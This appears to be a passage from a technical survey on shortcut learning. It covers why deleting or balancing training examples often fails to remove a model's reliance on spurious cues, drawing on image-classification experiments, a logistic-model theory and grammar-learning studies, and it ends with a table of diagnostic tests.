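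They then deleted training pictures to balance the groups, using labels for the background, the object or both. The first column of figures gives the percentage accuracy on the same mix of pictures as in training. The other columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed when one or both cues were misleading.

| Balanced for | Training mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
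|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Background and object | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing for the background removed that shortcut but more than tripled the drop caused by a misleading object. Balancing for the object roughly quadrupled the drop caused by a misleading background. In each case, the other cue still matched the car in about 95% of the remaining pictures.

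Each of these deletions left only about a tenth of the data, and there was no baseline that removed pictures at random, so some of the increase may come from having fewer pictures. But that cannot explain all of it, because GroupDRO kept every picture, and the drop for a misleading object still grew to 26.9 points when it used only background labels.

Despite these losses, accuracy on pictures where both cues were misleading rose from 28.4% with ordinary training to 56.8% after balancing for the background and to 30.7% after balancing for the object. Worst-group accuracy alone would therefore show an improvement even after balancing for the object, although accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading fell from 82.3% to 32.9%.

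Having two shortcuts in the data also complicates any ranking of examples by difficulty. After one pass over the data, the ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were 71% to 72%. JTT reduced the background problem and slightly worsened the object problem when its first model stopped after one pass, and did the reverse when that model stopped after two. An early-training score such as EL2N could depend just as much on when the experimenter computes it.

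### When neutralising one shortcut exposes another

Alavi's November 2026 theory explains how removing one shortcut can make a model worse on some groups. In the logistic model, each cue contributes its log-odds, which Alavi calls its salience. A group's margin is the salience of the core feature, plus the saliences of shortcuts that point to the right label, minus those of shortcuts that point to the wrong one. The model is correct on a group when that group's margin is positive.

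Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, shortcut A in 95% and shortcut B in 80%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. On an example where A points to the wrong label and B to the right one, the margin is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65, so the model is correct. Neutralising B, so that it no longer predicts the label, removes its 1.39 and lowers the margin to −0.74, which makes the model wrong.

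| Group, with the core feature correct | Nothing neutralised | B neutralised | A neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B help | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.59 |
| A misleads, B helps | 0.65 | −0.74 | 3.59 |
| A helps, B misleads | 3.75 | 5.14 | 0.81 |
| A and B mislead | −2.13 | −0.74 | 0.81 |

The model was right in the second group only because one shortcut offset the other. Neutralising B removes that help, even though it improves the worst group's margin from −2.13 to −0.74. Alavi proves that neutralising more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. It is not always necessary to neutralise every shortcut, because the core feature only has to outweigh those that remain. Here, the model classifies all four groups correctly after neutralising A alone.

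The theory covers edits that randomise a cue, such as replacing a picture's background, not deletion. Balancing B by deletion should have the same effect in the logistic model, but this is an inference. If the deletion makes B agree with each label half the time and leaves the other correlations unchanged, B's log-odds become zero and the other weights stay the same. By the balancing formula, balancing B would keep 40% of the data and balancing A only 10%, so the deletion that removes less data here is the one that harms a group. A ranking that also removed hard examples would change the core feature's correlation with the label, so the calculation would no longer be exact.

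Experiments with real photographs followed the predicted pattern. Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% in the group where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% in the group where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralised, to 85.8% with the watermark neutralised, and to 98.2% with both neutralised.

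A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Neutralising four of them reduced accuracy by 42 points in groups where only the other four pointed to the wrong class. Changing one cue at a time rarely changed a prediction, because the remaining cues outweighed it. Counting changed predictions therefore revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the model's margin revealed all eight. An experimenter who checks only whether predictions change could conclude too early that a shortcut has gone.

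### Related examples can support the same rule

Studies of grammar provide the clearest evidence that a language model can learn a pattern even when researchers remove direct examples of it from the training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually goes with a plural noun. They trained small models on about 100 million words, with and without the 2,448 such phrases they detected. A model was correct only if it preferred the right phrase to all four faulty versions, so guessing would score 6.25%.

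Accuracy was about 70% when the training data included the phrases and still 47% when it didn't. The search for phrases to remove probably missed a few, but further tests that deliberately left some in led to the same conclusion. Misra and Mahowald then removed related constructions too, such as "a few days is all we need", which treats a plural amount as singular. The models then assigned lower probability to the unseen phrases, and removing an equal amount of other text did not have the same effect.

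Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find such related sentences without guessing their form in advance. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences:

1. They ranked the training sentences by their estimated influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones.
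2. They used hand-written rules to set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself.
3. They deleted the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.
4. They retrained from the same initial weights and compared the result with deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

Influence-based deletion lowered accuracy more than random deletion for every phenomenon in all five pairs of runs. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs lowered accuracy less than influence-based deletion did. The effect was specific to each phenomenon, since removing the sentences chosen for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

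For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples did less damage than deleting the 60,000 indirect ones. This comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect for the indirect examples, because Dai and colleagues chose those by influence but picked the direct examples at random and left other direct examples in the corpus. Some of the largest losses were also on phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

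The results are encouraging for influence pruning because an influence score can find useful sentences that a search for the construction would miss. They also suggest how a shortcut could remain. If someone deletes every SNLI contradiction with "nobody", the contradictions with "no" and "nothing" may still lead the model to associate negation with contradiction. Neither study tested this inference from grammar to shortcuts.

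Indirect evidence is not always enough for a model to learn a pattern. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed direct examples, their larger models scored near or below chance on most of the grammatical properties, though removing the sentences that supported facts lowered these models' accuracy by only three to four points. They also describe an experiment by Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented words into training text. Models learned how to use the words from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

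### The model may have learned it earlier

Deleting fine-tuning examples cannot undo what a model learned in pretraining, though the remaining data may teach it a better rule. Fine-tuning may also just bring out behaviour the model already had, as Rosser and Lee suspected in their OLMo-3 experiments.

Li and colleagues found a possible case in the image-and-text model CLIP. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a watermark with Chinese text, and classifiers learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a watermark also raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points in three versions of CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet's labels. A web collection used to train two of those versions also contained watermarked cartons, so deleting such pictures from ImageNet would not affect what CLIP had learned from that collection.

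The effect on CLIP was limited. There were 50 test pictures of cartons, so a rise of 12 to 16 points is six to eight pictures. Across all of ImageNet's classes, the watermark raised the average predicted probability of "carton" by at most 0.03 percentage points.

Serrano and colleagues checked whether pretraining explained the word biases that remained in their models. They trained LSTMs, an older kind of language network, from random weights on the reweighted data. All of them showed strong evidence of bias, so pretraining was not necessary for it. On QNLI, only the LSTMs were clearly biased. But the LSTMs differed from the pretrained models in network type as well as pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

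### How to tell the reasons apart

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter must start from the same deletion and change one thing at a time. They should also use the usual controls for a deletion experiment, test the model on every combination of the known cues, and record margins as well as accuracy.

| Possible reason | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many shortcut examples remain | Use true labels to balance the cue completely | Reliance on the cue disappears |
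| Another cue overlaps with it | Also balance the overlapping cue, such as a word pair | Reliance falls further than with random deletion |
| A second shortcut has taken over | Change each cue separately in the test examples | The first cue has little effect and the second has more than before |
| Related examples support the same rule | Also delete the most influential examples that lack the cue | Reliance falls further than with random deletion |
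| The model learned it earlier | Start the same type of network from pretraining data without the shortcut | Reliance disappears with the same fine-tuning data |
| The test requires an unfamiliar skill | Test misleading cases in wording that is common in training | Accuracy is much higher than on the original test |

Testing whether the model learned the shortcut during pretraining takes the most compute, because it requires another pretraining run. Starting from random weights takes less, but the result can be misleading, since a network without pretraining may rely on the shortcut because it learned the core feature badly. Measuring the pretrained model's reliance on the cue before any fine-tuning is a useful first check. If that reliance is already strong, deleting fine-tuning examples is unlikely to be enough.
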